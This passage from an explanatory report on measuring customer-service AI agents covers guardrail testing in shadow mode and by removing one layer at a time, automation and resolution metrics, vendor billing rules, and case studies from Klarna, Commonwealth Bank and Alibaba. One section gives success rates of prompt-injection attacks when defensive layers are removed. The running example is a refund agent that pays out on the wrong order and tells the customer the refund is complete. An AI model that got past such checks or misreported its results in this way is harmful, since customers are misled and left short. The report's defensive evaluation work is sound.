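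Pal and colleagues don't treat every disagreement between the old and new versions as an error. A stronger model judges unlabeled examples without seeing the guardrail's decision. Independent reviewers then settle the disagreements and check a sample of the agreements to find cases that both models got wrong.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a trial of a check for plausible but false content in an agent's output. The check's first run on live output revealed a systematic false alarm, which Wu fixed before the check could affect anything. Before reading the trial data, Wu also set the conditions for switching the check on, so that enthusiasm for the tool wouldn't influence the decision.

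During the first 12 days of enforcement, the check flagged nothing. Wu reported its precision as undefined, because no flags can mean either that nothing went wrong or that the check missed everything. At one point in development, the enforcing mode had been doing nothing, without producing an error. The retailer should therefore send a known bad request through a new check right after switching it on.

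Two weeks in shadow mode would cover about 5,000 of the retailer's conversations. A check with a 1% false-block rate would flag about 50 honest customers, enough to estimate that rate roughly. But only about five of the conversations would be attacks, so the retailer would need test attacks to estimate the miss rate. It could decide in advance to enforce the check only if it flags under 1% of honest customers and catches at least a third of the test attacks that the existing checks miss.

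Shadow mode also misses some effects of enforcement. Because it doesn't block or change anything, customers don't rephrase their messages, and later checks still receive the original text. Briefly enforcing the guardrails on, say, 5% of conversations can reveal these problems before they affect everybody.

### Removing one check at a time

To find out what each check contributes, the retailer can run the same test cases through the full stack and then through versions with one check switched off. It should do this in a copy of the system where refunds don't move money. For the three checks in the second calculation above, with overlapping misses, the results might look like this:

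| Checks running | Harmful cases that pass, out of 1,000 | Legitimate conversations stopped, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 80 | 395 |
| Without the message classifier | 80 | 298 |
| Without the refund reviewer | 140 | 199 |
| Without the fraud model | 100 | 298 |

The message classifier catches 80% of harmful cases on its own, but in this stack it catches nothing that the refund reviewer would miss. Switching it off would spare 97 honest customers and let no additional attacks through. Before doing so, the retailer should test the stack against other kinds of attack and consider what happens when the reviewer is down.

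In published tests that removed individual layers, the effects differed a good deal. Without *AgentVisor*'s check on whether an action was suitable, 39% of direct attacks succeeded. Indirect attacks succeeded 13% of the time without its tracking of untrusted data and 9% without its check for altered inputs. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that a final check on responses stopped about 60% of the attacks that had passed two earlier layers. This rate is more useful than the share of all attacks the check stops, because the earlier layers have already removed the easy ones.

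During these tests, every check should run on every case, even if another check has already blocked it. Otherwise the retailer can't tell from the records which checks would have caught the same attack. The retailer also has to decide how to count cases that a check sends to a person. One of Yang's models missed 1.4% of harmful actions if these cases counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. The lower figure is appropriate only if somebody reviews those cases and stops the harmful ones.

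Test cases may differ from what customers write, so reviewers should also read samples of live runs. Reading the blocked runs shows how often the checks stop honest customers. In Bhowmik's study, one defense withheld memories from the agent with no measurable loss of accuracy, but a reviewer who read a sample of 50 withheld memories found nothing in 48 of them that justified withholding them.

Reviewing allowed conversations can reveal what the checks miss, but harmful ones are rare. If 2 of 9,600 allowed conversations are harmful, a random sample of 200 has only about a 4% chance of including at least one of them. The retailer should also sample conversations that scored just below a threshold, involved large refunds or were followed by complaints, and weight the results to account for each conversation's chance of selection. Reviewers should not know which conversations the checks blocked,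 because knowing could influence their judgment.

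## What automation percentages count, and what to count instead

The retailer's checks stop some harmful runs and its graders estimate how many bad ones remain, but managers will also ask whether the agent is worth its cost. They are usually given the share of conversations that the agent handled without staff, which software can calculate as soon as the month ends. The kettle refund raises that share, as does every conversation in which the customer gives up.

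### Numerators and denominators

Companies have several names for this kind of percentage and use them loosely. These are common meanings:

| Rate | Numerator | Denominator | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | Cases that software finished without any work by staff | All cases the company received, on every channel | No employee touched the case |
| Deflection rate | Contacts that staff would have handled but never received | Contacts that staff would have received without the agent | The customer did not contact an employee |
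| Containment rate | Conversations with the agent that ended without reaching a person | All conversations with the agent | The customer did not reach an employee |
| Resolution rate | Conversations that the company or its vendor considers solved | Conversations the agent took part in, or only those it answered | Depends on who decides, and how |
| First-contact resolution | Cases solved correctly, with no return about the same problem within a set period | All cases | The problem stays solved |

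The choice of denominator can change the result a good deal. Suppose 7,000 of the refund agent's 10,000 conversations never reach a person, so containment is 70%. If the retailer also receives 4,000 phone calls that the agent has no part in, the automation rate is 7,000 out of 14,000, or 50%. It falls to 48% if the 300 refunds that an employee approved don't count as automated. A vendor might instead leave out 1,000 conversations in which the customer asked for a person straight away, and report 7,000 out of 9,000, or 78%. (All figures about the retailer are illustrative, as before.)

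Deflection is the hardest of these rates to check, because nobody can observe a phone call that did not happen. A customer who reads a help page and doesn't call may have found the answer, or may never have intended to call.

Containment has a different problem. It counts conversations rather than customers, so if the customer with the cracked grinder comes back twice and never reaches a person, the retailer records three contained conversations.

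### How Intercom charges for Fin

A resolution rate depends on what counts as solved. Intercom has published an unusually detailed rule because it charges for its customer-service agent, Fin, by results. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom charges $0.99 for each confirmed or assumed resolution. The customer confirms a resolution by writing something like "that helped". Intercom assumes one if the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. For companies that use Fin with another firm's help-desk software, Intercom waits 24 hours before assuming a resolution, according to Fin's pricing page.

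Under this rule, the kettle refund would be an assumed resolution. The customer reads that her refund is complete and closes the chat. A day later the conversation counts as resolved, possibly before the money arrives and she can see that it is $45 short.

Intercom acknowledges that it charges when a frustrated customer just leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and transfers the case. It advises companies to set up rules that make such transfers more likely.

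The rule also protects the buyer. Intercom doesn't charge when Fin only returns a greeting, when a customer ignores Fin's clarifying question, or when a technical error interrupts the work. If a customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period, Intercom deducts the charge. The rule doesn't mention customers who phone or open a new conversation, so a company should probably assume it pays in those cases.

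It is less clear how Intercom bills for conversations in which the customer asks for a person. Sher writes that Intercom never charges when a customer explicitly asks for one. But the same page describes a setting that makes Fin collect information before a transfer, and if the customer asks for a person and then goes silent without supplying it, Intercom counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it.

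On March 12, 2026, Intercom renamed its billing unit from "resolutions" to "outcomes" and also began charging for some transfers to employees. A company can write a Procedure, a set of steps for Fin to follow, that ends with such a transfer. If the retailer has Fin collect a photo and an order number for each damage claim before passing it to an employee, each transfer would cost $0.99. A transfer made because Fin could not answer a question would be free, although the same employee might receive both.

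Intercom argues that in the first case Fin did what the company had set it up to do. That is fair, since an employee who receives a photo and an order number can work faster. But an "outcome" on the invoice may now be a problem that a person still had to solve. Intercom leaves these transfers out of Fin's resolution rate, so a company's invoice can list more outcomes than its dashboard shows resolutions.

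The rule is a defensible basis for billing. Many satisfied customers leave without confirming that their problem was solved, so a vendor that charged only for confirmed resolutions would do a lot of good work for free. Intercom also can't know what later arrives in a customer's bank account. But the rule is too generous as a measure of solved problems, and a company that copies the resolution rate into its own reports adopts the vendor's definition of success.

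### How Amazon measures the same thing

AWS's *AI agent metrics* lists the measures in Amazon Connect, Amazon's software for customer-service centers. The handoff rate is the share of contacts that the agent escalated, roughly the reverse of containment. The invocation success rate treats only technical failures, such as timeouts, as failures, so the kettle refund would count as a success.

The goal success rate comes closer to what the retailer needs. A language model reads the whole session record and judges whether the agent achieved the customer's main goal, gave an accurate and complete result, and used suitable tools. Unlike Fin's measure, it doesn't count a session as a success just because the customer went silent. But the model makes grading mistakes, and it can't account for complaints that arrive after scoring.

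For a separate completeness score, AWS treats a request as covered if the agent acknowledged it and intended to act on it. An agent that promises a refund but never issues it could therefore get a perfect completeness score.

The table shows how the measures would treat five cases.

| Case | Containment | Fin's billing rule | AWS's goal success rate | First-contact resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
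| Right refund, and the customer says nothing more | Success | Charged | Probably success | Success |
| Refund on the kettle, and the customer phones later | Success | Charged | Failure, if the grader notices the grinder | Failure |
| Wrong answer about the policy, and the customer gives up | Success | Charged | Failure, if the grader knows the policy | Failure |
| Agent collects a photo and passes the case on as planned, and an employee refunds the grinder | Failure | Charged | Could be either | Success |
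| Customer asks for a person, who refunds the grinder | Failure | Not charged | Probably failure | Success |

Containment gets four of the five wrong if the retailer's aim is to solve the customer's problem.

### A month with 70% containment

Suppose the 10,000 conversations are all first contacts about a problem. A month later, the retailer knows how each one turned out:

| Result | Conversations |
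|---|---|
| Agent solved the problem, and the customer did not return | 4,200 |
| Customer returned about the same problem | 1,400 |
| Customer gave up | 900 |
| Customer got a wrong result, such as a refund on the wrong order | 500 |
| Agent transferred the case to an employee | 3,000 |

The first four rows add up to the 7,000 contained conversations. The agent solved only 4,200 of the 10,000 problems (42%) at first contact.

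The retailer needs unit costs to turn this into money. A run costs $0.60, including model calls, checks and software. Handling a case, or a customer who returns, takes $6 of an employee's time. A wrong result costs $20 to fix. A customer who gives up costs $15 in lost future profit.

The simple calculation uses only the first two prices. Without the agent, employees would handle 10,000 cases for $60,000. With it, the retailer pays $6,000 for the runs and $18,000 for the 3,000 transferred cases. The saving is $36,000 a month.

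This leaves out all the failures, including those of employees. Suppose that when people handle the cases, 10% of customers return, 1% get a wrong result and 3% give up. These rates also apply to the 3,000 cases that the agent hands over. The full cost is

cost = $0.60 × runs + $6 × (cases handled by employees + returns) + $20 × wrong results + $15 × customers who give up

| Cost | People alone | Agent and people |
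|---|---|---|
| Runs | $0 | $6,000 (10,000) |
| Cases handled by employees | $60,000 (10,000) | $18,000 (3,000) |
| Returns | $6,000 (1,000) | $10,200 (1,700) |
| Wrong results | $2,000 (100) | $10,600 (530) |
| Customers who give up | $4,500 (300) | $14,850 (990) |
| **Total** | **$72,500** | **$59,650** |

The saving is now $12,850, about a third of the first figure. The table doesn't include pay for the engineers who maintain the agent, which would reduce the saving further.

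The number of cases solved at first contact drops from 8,600 to 6,780, of which the agent solves 4,200 and employees solve 2,580 after a transfer. The retailer spends less in total, but its cost per case solved at first contact rises from $8.43 to $8.80.

The total is the better guide for deciding whether to keep the agent, as long as the prices are right, because it includes a charge for every failure. But the $15 charge for each customer who gives up is mostly a guess. With the agent, 690 more customers give up each month, so the saving disappears if losing one costs more than about $34. That is plausible for a retailer that sells $85 coffee grinders to people who might come back for years. The cost per solved case depends on the same guess, but its rise is a sign that the agent is saving money partly by solving fewer problems.

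The calculation also shows how a containment target can backfire. Suppose a manager hides the button for reaching a person, and 1,000 of the transferred cases stay with the agent. These are harder than average, so the agent solves only 200. Of the other customers, 400 return, 300 give up and 100 get a wrong result. Containment rises to 80% and the simple saving to $42,000, but the full saving falls to $11,200.

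Now suppose the retailer doesn't change the button, but learns to recognize 500 of the 900 customers who are about to give up and transfers those 500 to an employee. Containment falls to 65%, but the full saving rises to $16,725. A case handled by an employee costs $7.25 on average, including failures, so the retailer should transfer any case that would cost more than that with the agent.

If the retailer paid for this agent under Fin's rule, its bill would depend on how the 1,400 customers came back. If half of them reopened the same conversation and none of the others had asked for a person, Intercom would charge for 6,300 resolutions, or $6,237. That is $1.49 for each of the 4,200 problems the agent solved, 50% more than the $0.99 list price.

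### Linking runs to refunds, returns and complaints

None of this works unless the retailer can find out what happened after each conversation. The traces contain only the agent's side. The refund is in the payment system, the second contact may be in the phone log, and the complaint may be in somebody's inbox. The case number that the harness put in the trace links these records to the conversation.

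For the kettle refund, the records might look like this:

| Day | System | Record | Case number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agent's trace | Complaint about a cracked grinder; ended without a transfer | 58213 |
| 0 | Payment system | Refund R-90417, kettle, $40 | 58213 |
| 7 | Phone log | Customer says she is $45 short on a grinder | 58790 |

The phone system opened a new case, as such systems often do, so the retailer needs a rule for linking a new contact to an earlier one. Matching by order number would fail here because the agent attached the first case to the kettle order and the customer is calling about the grinder. Matching by customer would work, but it would also link an unrelated question about a delivery. A reasonable rule is to match by customer within the set period, then have a model or a reviewer decide whether the two contacts concern the same problem. Reviewers should check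 some of these decisions, because each wrong link causes a solved case to be counted as a failure.

Once the records are joined, software can sort most of the cases:

1. If an employee took over the conversation, the case counts as transferred.
2. If the customer contacted the retailer again about the same problem within the period, it counts as a return.
3. If the payment record doesn't match what the customer was entitled to, it counts as a wrong result.
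4. The other cases are either solved or abandoned.

A case can meet more than one condition. The kettle refund was a wrong result and also led to a return, so the retailer should set the order of the rules in advance and count each case once. Otherwise, the calculation would include the cost of the same failure twice.

The fourth group is the difficult one to count, because satisfied customers and customers who have given up both stay silent. The records sometimes help distinguish them. A customer who asked for a refund she was entitled to and never received it probably gave up. For questions that involve no payment, the retailer can ask a random sample of customers a few days later whether they still have the problem. It can also have reviewers read a sample of the conversations. Both methods give a monthly estimate rather than an answer for each case, so the 900 in the example would in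 practice have a margin of error.

### Why the results have to wait

The retailer also has to wait to see which customers come back. Suppose 60% of those who will return do so within three days and 80% within seven. After three days, the retailer would know about only 840 of the 1,400 returns. If it counted the other 560 as solved, it would report first-contact resolution of 47.6% instead of the true 42%.

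Recent conversations therefore always look better than old ones. A chart that includes yesterday's conversations will show an improvement at its right-hand edge every day. The simplest remedy is to give every conversation the same waiting period and report it only when that period is over.

Seven days, a common choice, is too short for refunds because the money may take several days to arrive and the customer then has to notice the amount. The kettle customer called on the seventh day and could easily have called on the ninth. The retailer could look at a few months of past returns and choose a period that covers about 95% of them, which might be two or three weeks. It also has to finish the job before it deletes the messages, which happens after 30 days for most runs in the earlier plan.

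### Coding, sales and back-office agents

Other agents have their own equivalents of the containment rate. The easiest thing to count is usually some form of activity, but the result that matters comes later and is recorded in a different system.

| Agent | Easy count | Better measure | When it is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Share of code it wrote, or changes accepted | Accepted changes that nobody had to undo or repair, per hour of human work including review | Weeks later |
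| Sales agent | Leads qualified or meetings booked | Profit from completed sales, less cancellations and returns | After a full sales cycle |
| Back-office agent | Documents processed without staff | Cost per correctly processed document, including corrections | After the next reconciliation or audit |
| Assistant for employees | Active users | Time and errors in a finished piece of work | After several rounds of the same work |

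For sales, Fin charges $9.99 per qualification, according to Sher. A qualification means that Fin has matched a potential customer to the company's criteria and routed them onward. Booking a call counts, and so does sending the person to a self-service signup page, though neither is a sale. A company that loosened its criteria would get more qualifications and a larger invoice, possibly with no more revenue.

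For back-office work, a count of finished documents would include those with errors, such as the expense claim in Wang and colleagues' survey in which the agent recorded a sightseeing tour as a conference activity. Such errors may surface only when an accountant reads the claim, so the retailer should review a random sample of documents every month rather than waiting for the annual audit.

Usage figures for internal assistants are especially easy to overrate. Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, notes that Microsoft's dashboard for its Copilot assistant counts a person as active after one intentional action in 28 days, so it counts an employee who tries the tool occasionally the same as one whose work it has transformed. Young also cites a finding by the workforce-monitoring company ActivTrak that 82% of AI users keep using it from one quarter to the next, but only about 2% consistently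 embed it in their work.

Young, who works at a consultancy, proposes measuring this in five stages, from first noticing a tool to relying on it, each with thresholds that software can calculate from usage records. The method covers teams rather than individuals, partly because employees who feel watched may change how they use the tool. So far it has worked only on simulated users, and Young says the thresholds need testing against real results. Even an accurate version would show only that work had changed, not whether it had improved.

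### What automation percentages are good for

The retailer should still track containment. It is very easy to calculate, requires no reviewers, and is available within minutes, while first-contact resolution takes weeks to measure.

That speed makes containment a good alarm for faults that operators shouldn't wait three weeks to discover. If containment drops from 70% to 40% between 2 and 3 p.m., the payment system may have stopped responding. If it jumps to 95%, the transfer to employees may be broken.

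Containment also helps with staffing, since it shows how many cases will reach employees tomorrow. At $30 an hour, a case that costs $6 to handle takes 12 minutes, so 3,000 transferred cases need 600 hours of work a month. The 1,700 customers who return need another 340 hours, so a manager who used containment alone would schedule less than two-thirds of the hours needed.

For some simple questions, containment is also a fair approximation of success. If a customer asks whether her payment has gone through, gets the answer from the payment system and leaves, she almost certainly got what she wanted. Problems arise when a company uses the same percentage to measure success with damaged goods and disputed charges, or bases staffing decisions on it.

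### Klarna from 2024 to 2026

In February 2024, the Swedish buy-now-pay-later company Klarna announced that its new AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer-service chats. Klarna equated this with the work of 700 full-time employees and predicted a $40 million improvement in profit for the year (full announcement in FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). Fortune (2024) reported that the assistant seemed to have changed how Klarna hired.

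Along with its automation figures, Klarna reported that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11. A fall in repeat inquiries is the kind of result a company should look for, but the announcement doesn't explain how Klarna measured it, and one month is a short time to count people who come back.

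Klarna didn't explain the 700 in its announcement either. 2.3 million conversations divided among 700 people would be nearly 3,300 each per month, or about one every three minutes of an eight-hour working day. That is hard to reconcile with 11 minutes per inquiry, unless people handled several chats at once or Klarna left out many of the conversations. The engineer and writer Gergely Orosz tried the assistant that year and found that it made nothing up, but mostly repeated help pages and quickly transferred him to a person.

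In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organizing the company's customer service and that quality had fallen as a result. Klarna wanted customers to always be able to reach a person and had started recruiting freelancers who could choose their own hours (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*).

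This was a smaller change than abandoning AI, which is how many accounts treat it. The new scheme had two freelancers at the time. A spokesperson told Ivanova that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and was still not replacing most employees who left. Klarna had also never stopped using people for customer service. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Klarna hoped the freelancers would eventually replace the few thousand agents it employed through outside firms.

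By November 2025, Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, Customer Experience Dive reported. Klarna still said customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. But Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told the publication that Klarna had focused too much on cutting costs, that customers had complained of generic answers, and that the company had laid off experienced staff. Siemiatkowski denies the layoffs. He said in a podcast interview, also covered by Customer Experience Dive, that the agents had worked for outside firms, which moved them to other clients.

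Klarna's accounts don't show whether its assistant saves money. Klarna spent $53 million on customer service and operations in the third quarter of 2025, up from $44 million a year earlier. In the second quarter of 2026, it spent $58 million, up from $51 million (Klarna, 2026). The assistant may still have saved money, because the business grew over the same period and might have spent even more without the assistant. These figures also include operations other than customer service.

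Here too, the result depends on the denominator. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, Klarna's spending on service and operations rose by 14%, its active consumers by 8% and its revenue by 27%. It therefore spent about 5% more per consumer but about 10% less per dollar of revenue. These figures can be used to argue that the assistant has failed or to defend it, but neither shows what Klarna would have spent without it.

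Klarna's headcount is no better as evidence. Klarna reported 49% fewer employees in the fourth quarter of 2025 than three years earlier, but that number excludes agents who work for outside firms. The company has kept growing since, and reported 122 million active consumers in the third quarter, 7% more than a year before (Klarna, 2026). The comparison with 853 agents is now a year old. Klarna could publish a more useful figure, the share of problems that the assistant solved for good, by type of question, along with the same share for human agents.

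### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer calls. According to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, the bank claimed that the bot had reduced the number of calls.

But the union's members reported rising call numbers, offers of overtime, and team leaders having to answer phones. The union accused the bank of refusing to disclose its call figures and took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

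In August, the bank reversed the decision. It told Information Age, a magazine for Australian IT professionals, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs had not been redundant. It apologized to the 45 employees and let them choose between staying in their jobs, moving to other jobs at the bank, and leaving with a payment.

The two sides explain the mistake differently. The bank's statement mentions neither call volumes nor any fault in the bot. The Finance Sector Union writes that managers admitted they had not properly considered that an increase in calls would last for several months. The union had an obvious interest in presenting the reversal as a victory, but the bank's admission of an error supports the core of the union's account. Neither statement gives the number of calls before or after.

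The bot may have worked as intended. Suppose a bank gets 20,000 calls a month and a bot takes over 2,000 of them. If demand rises by 3,000 calls in the same month, employees have to answer 21,000, which is 1,000 more than before. The bot's figures would still correctly show 2,000 calls handled without staff. To decide how many employees it needs, the bank has to count the calls that reach them for long enough to tell a busy month from a lasting change.

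## Measuring what the agent changed with control groups and field experiments

The retailer's saving of $12,850 a month depended on the assumption that 10% of customers would come back if employees handled every case. The retailer can measure that percentage with a control group of comparable cases or workers without the agent.

### When the agent gets the easy cases

The simplest comparison is between the cases that the agent handled and those that employees handled in the same month. It usually flatters the agent, because employees get the cases that the agent couldn't solve or never received. Suppose repeat contacts for the refund agent look like this (new illustrative figures):

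| Cases | Repeat contacts with the agent | Repeat contacts with employees |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 520 of 6,500 (8%) | 20 of 500 (4%) |
| Difficult | 180 of 500 (36%) | 600 of 2,500 (24%) |
| All | 700 of 7,000 (10%) | 620 of 3,000 (21%) |

For both kinds of case, customers come back more often after dealing with the agent than after dealing with an employee, even though the agent looks twice as good in the bottom row.

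An analyst can compare simple cases with other simple cases, as the table does, but only if the records show which cases are simple. If impatient customers tend to end up with employees and nobody records their impatience, the comparison is still biased. The same problem arises with coding agents. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) criticizes studies that compare how often projects accept different agents' code, because the differences combine the effects of the model, the tool and the people using it.

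### Random assignment of cases or workers

The harness can avoid this bias by randomly assigning each new case to the agent or an employee. On average, both groups then have the same mix of customers, even in characteristics that nobody recorded, so the difference between the groups' results is the agent's effect.

The harness should assign customers, rather than conversations, to groups so that a returning customer stays in the same group. The analyst must also count each customer in her original group, even if the agent later transferred her to an employee. Counting transferred customers in the employees' group would bring back the bias in the table.

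If a share *p* of customers come back and the groups contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ customers, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

With *p* at 10% and 5,000 customers in each group, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. If 8,000 customers are assigned to the agent and 2,000 to employees, the margin is 1.5 points. Based on the earlier figures, handling a case without the agent costs about $1.29 more, so the smaller control group adds about $2,600 a month and the larger one $6,400. The retailer should probably choose the smaller group.

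Sometimes a company has to assign workers instead of cases to the test and control groups, because an employee who supervises an agent may also handle other customers differently. Assigning cases within one person's queue would miss that effect. Precision then depends more on the number of workers than on the number of chats, because one worker's chats tend to resemble each other. With ten employees in each group, two unusually good ones could determine the result, however many customers they served.

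### Staggered introduction and difference-in-differences

A company that plans to give everyone the tool can introduce it one team at a time and use the teams still waiting as the control group. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied such an introduction among 5,179 customer-support workers, using an AI assistant that suggested replies. Access to the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14% on average, by 34% for new and low-skilled workers, and hardly at all for the most experienced.

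Teams should get the tool in random order. If managers start with the most eager team, its enthusiasm will look like an effect of the tool. A team that got the tool in January is also a poor control for one that gets it in March, because the January team may still be learning to use it.

Difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed:

effect = (agent group after − agent group before) − (control group after − control group before)

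Suppose the retailer gives the agent to one of two support teams in January. Repeat contacts fall from 12% to 11% in that team, and from 13% to 9% in the other team because the Christmas rush is over. The effect is (11 − 12) − (9 − 13) = +3 percentage points, so the agent has made things worse even though repeat contacts fell in its team.

The method assumes that both teams would have changed by the same amount without the agent. This is more believable if their rates moved together over the previous year, but something else, such as a new manager, could still have affected one team in January. Random assignment makes such a coincidence less likely.

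### Alibaba's test of an agent

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that combined both methods on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. The experiment covered 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. After two weeks without the agent, Alibaba gave it to 302 randomly chosen workers for 17 days, while the other 345 continued without it.

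The agent identified the customer's problem, asked questions and followed the company's standard procedures. It handled only standardized problems, which made up 5.8% of all chats. A worker supervised each of its chats and could take over, while also handling other customers in the usual way. Alibaba's software applied the same eligibility rule to the control workers' chats, so the researchers could compare eligible chats in both groups.

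They estimated the effect, β, from each worker's average result on each day:

result = β × agent available + worker's usual level + day's usual level + controls + error

"Agent available" is 1 for workers with the agent during the 17 days and 0 otherwise. The worker's usual level accounts for lasting differences between workers, and the day's usual level accounts for anything that affected everyone at once, such as a sale. The controls include the previous day's workload and mix of customers.

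| Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts within seven days | Customer rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −3.2% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Eligible for the agent | −16.8% | No significant change | −0.412 |
| Not eligible | −1.8% | No significant change | +0.091 |

The paper treats logarithmic changes as percentages. This makes little difference for small changes, but the exact fall for eligible chats is 15.5%.

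In eligible chats, repeat contacts rose by an estimated 2.3 points, though the standard error is consistent with anything from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 5.2. When the researchers analyzed the data by hour instead of by day, they found a significant rise of 2.5 points. The agent may therefore have solved slightly fewer problems than people did, although the researchers concluded that its effect was limited.

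### Effects on cases the agent never handled

Chats that were ineligible for the agent also became shorter, and customers rated them higher. Workers with the agent switched away from these chats less often and spent about six seconds less per chat attending to other customers. Ineligible chats were 94% of the total, and a rough weighting suggests that they accounted for more than half of the overall time saving.

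Researchers call such an effect on other cases a spillover. If Alibaba had randomly divided each worker's eligible chats between the agent and the worker, both groups of chats would have come from the same, less distracted workers, so the comparison would have missed part of the benefit.

The benefit may also depend on staffing. During the experiment, treated workers handled about as many chats at once as control workers. A company that cut staff as soon as it deployed the agent would probably lose the extra attention that workers gave other customers.

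Suppose the refund agent handles half of the retailer's customers, and the wait for an employee falls from ten minutes to four. Customers in the control group benefit too, so comparing the groups understates the agent's effect. Spillovers can also make the comparison overstate it. If the agent transfers many angry customers to employees at busy times, control customers wait longer and get worse results.

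The retailer can reduce the problem by giving the agent to whole teams with separate queues. It can also switch the agent on and off for everyone on randomly chosen days and compare the days, as long as few cases run from one day into the next.

### What happened when people took over

Wang, Zhu and colleagues also divided 11,069 of the agent's chats by whether and why a person took over. An algorithm triggered a technical escalation when a request exceeded the agent's abilities, and an emotional one when it detected frustration or doubt. In other cases, the supervising worker stepped in before the algorithm triggered an escalation.

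| Type of chat | Share | Duration, as published | Duration, exact | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No escalation | 35.0% | −64.6% | −48% | No significant change | −0.858 |
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +19.1% | +21% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +40.8% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker stepped in | 12.3% | +9.5% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |

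These results are weaker evidence than the overall ones because random assignment doesn't make these groups comparable. The researchers matched each chat with one that a control worker had handled alone, using twelve characteristics, including the type of problem and the tone of the customer's first message. But the type of escalation becomes known only later in the chat. Every customer in the emotional group seemed frustrated or doubtful, while many of their matches, who had only started out similar, probably stayed calm. Some of the frustrated customers would have become frustrated even if a person had handled the whole chat, so the comparison probably exaggerates the harm.

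For chats without escalation, the bias is probably in the opposite direction. The 48% time saving is likely too high because this group excludes the chats that went wrong. The fall in ratings is more striking here because these should have been the agent's best chats. Weighted by their share, they account for about two thirds of the fall across all four groups.

The paper suggests that customers disliked how the agent communicated, since they didn't come back more often. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test different communication styles.

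After emotional escalations, workers sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with about ten after other types, and took the initiative less often. The researchers think that workers gave up on chats that seemed beyond repair, and they recommend stepping in earlier. Pay may also have contributed, because workers received a quality bonus for ordinary chats but were apparently paid only by volume for chats eligible for the agent.

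The better results in chats that workers took over don't prove that earlier takeovers help, because the workers chose those chats. To test this, the retailer could have the harness transfer a random half of chats to a worker at the customer's first sign of frustration and leave the rest to the usual escalation rules. Comparing the two groups, including customers who were never transferred, would measure the effect of the earlier trigger.

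The agent dates from 2024, and 73% of the chats it finished alone were about payments. A newer agent may solve more problems and annoy fewer customers, so the retailer shouldn't copy these percentages into a forecast.

### Ratings from one customer in six

Only 17% of the Taobao chats received a rating. The share was similar in both groups, which is reassuring, but the kinds of customers who left ratings could still differ between the groups.

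Suppose the retailer has 1,000 customers in each group, of whom 800 are satisfied and 200 are not. Satisfied customers often leave a rating to thank an employee, but fewer do so to thank software.

| Group | Ratings from satisfied customers | Ratings from dissatisfied customers | Response rate | Dissatisfied, among ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 120 of 800 | 50 of 200 | 17% | 29% |
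| Agent | 100 of 800 | 70 of 200 | 17% | 41% |

The survey shows a 12-point gap where none exists, and both figures are far above the true 20%. A similar effect could explain part of the fall in Taobao's ratings.

Sending more surveys wouldn't remove the bias. The retailer would do better to choose 200 nonrespondents from each group and try hard to reach them, for example by phone. It should also give more weight to outcomes it can observe for nearly everyone, such as wrong refunds and repeat contacts.

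### An assistant for human workers

Alibaba had already run a larger experiment with a tool that advised workers instead of talking to customers. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 fairly new workers who handled about 2.56 million chats over eight weeks. From late January 2024, about half received suggested diagnoses and solutions, which they could send, edit or ignore.

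Access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1% and raised ratings by 0.042 points. Workers identified the customer's problem 7.9% faster. The share of customers who came back within three days didn't change, and that estimate is precise to within about 0.4 points either way.

Workers used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats, so the effect of access understates what the assistant did when they used it. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because workers with lower past ratings used it more. The researchers instead used the random assignment:

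effect of use = effect of access on the result / effect of access on use

In the ratings data, access raised the share of chats in which workers used the assistant by 0.228. Dividing the effect of access on ratings, 0.042 points, by 0.228 gives the effect of using the assistant in every chat, about 0.18 points. This assumes that access doesn't affect workers who ignore the suggestions. The result applies only to workers who used the assistant because they had access.

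The average combines opposite effects on low-rated and high-rated workers. Among the fifth of workers with the lowest past ratings, access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.812 points. Among the top fifth, it lowered ratings by 0.283 points and raised repeat contacts by 0.9 points. When top workers used the assistant, they spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly. The researchers suspect that the assistant disrupted these workers' routines.

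The assistant raised ratings and the agent lowered them, but neither clearly reduced repeat contacts, perhaps partly because the assistant didn't change what workers were allowed to offer. A customer who needed a refund that the rules didn't allow still couldn't get one, even if the explanation was quick and polite.

### Sales in online retail

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured sales instead of service quality. A large cross-border shopping site tested generative AI in seven parts of its business between September 2023 and June 2024. The researchers had detailed sales data for five of the experiments, plus another comparison for the chatbot.

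| Use of AI | Compared with | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | Automatic message that no service was available | +16.3% |
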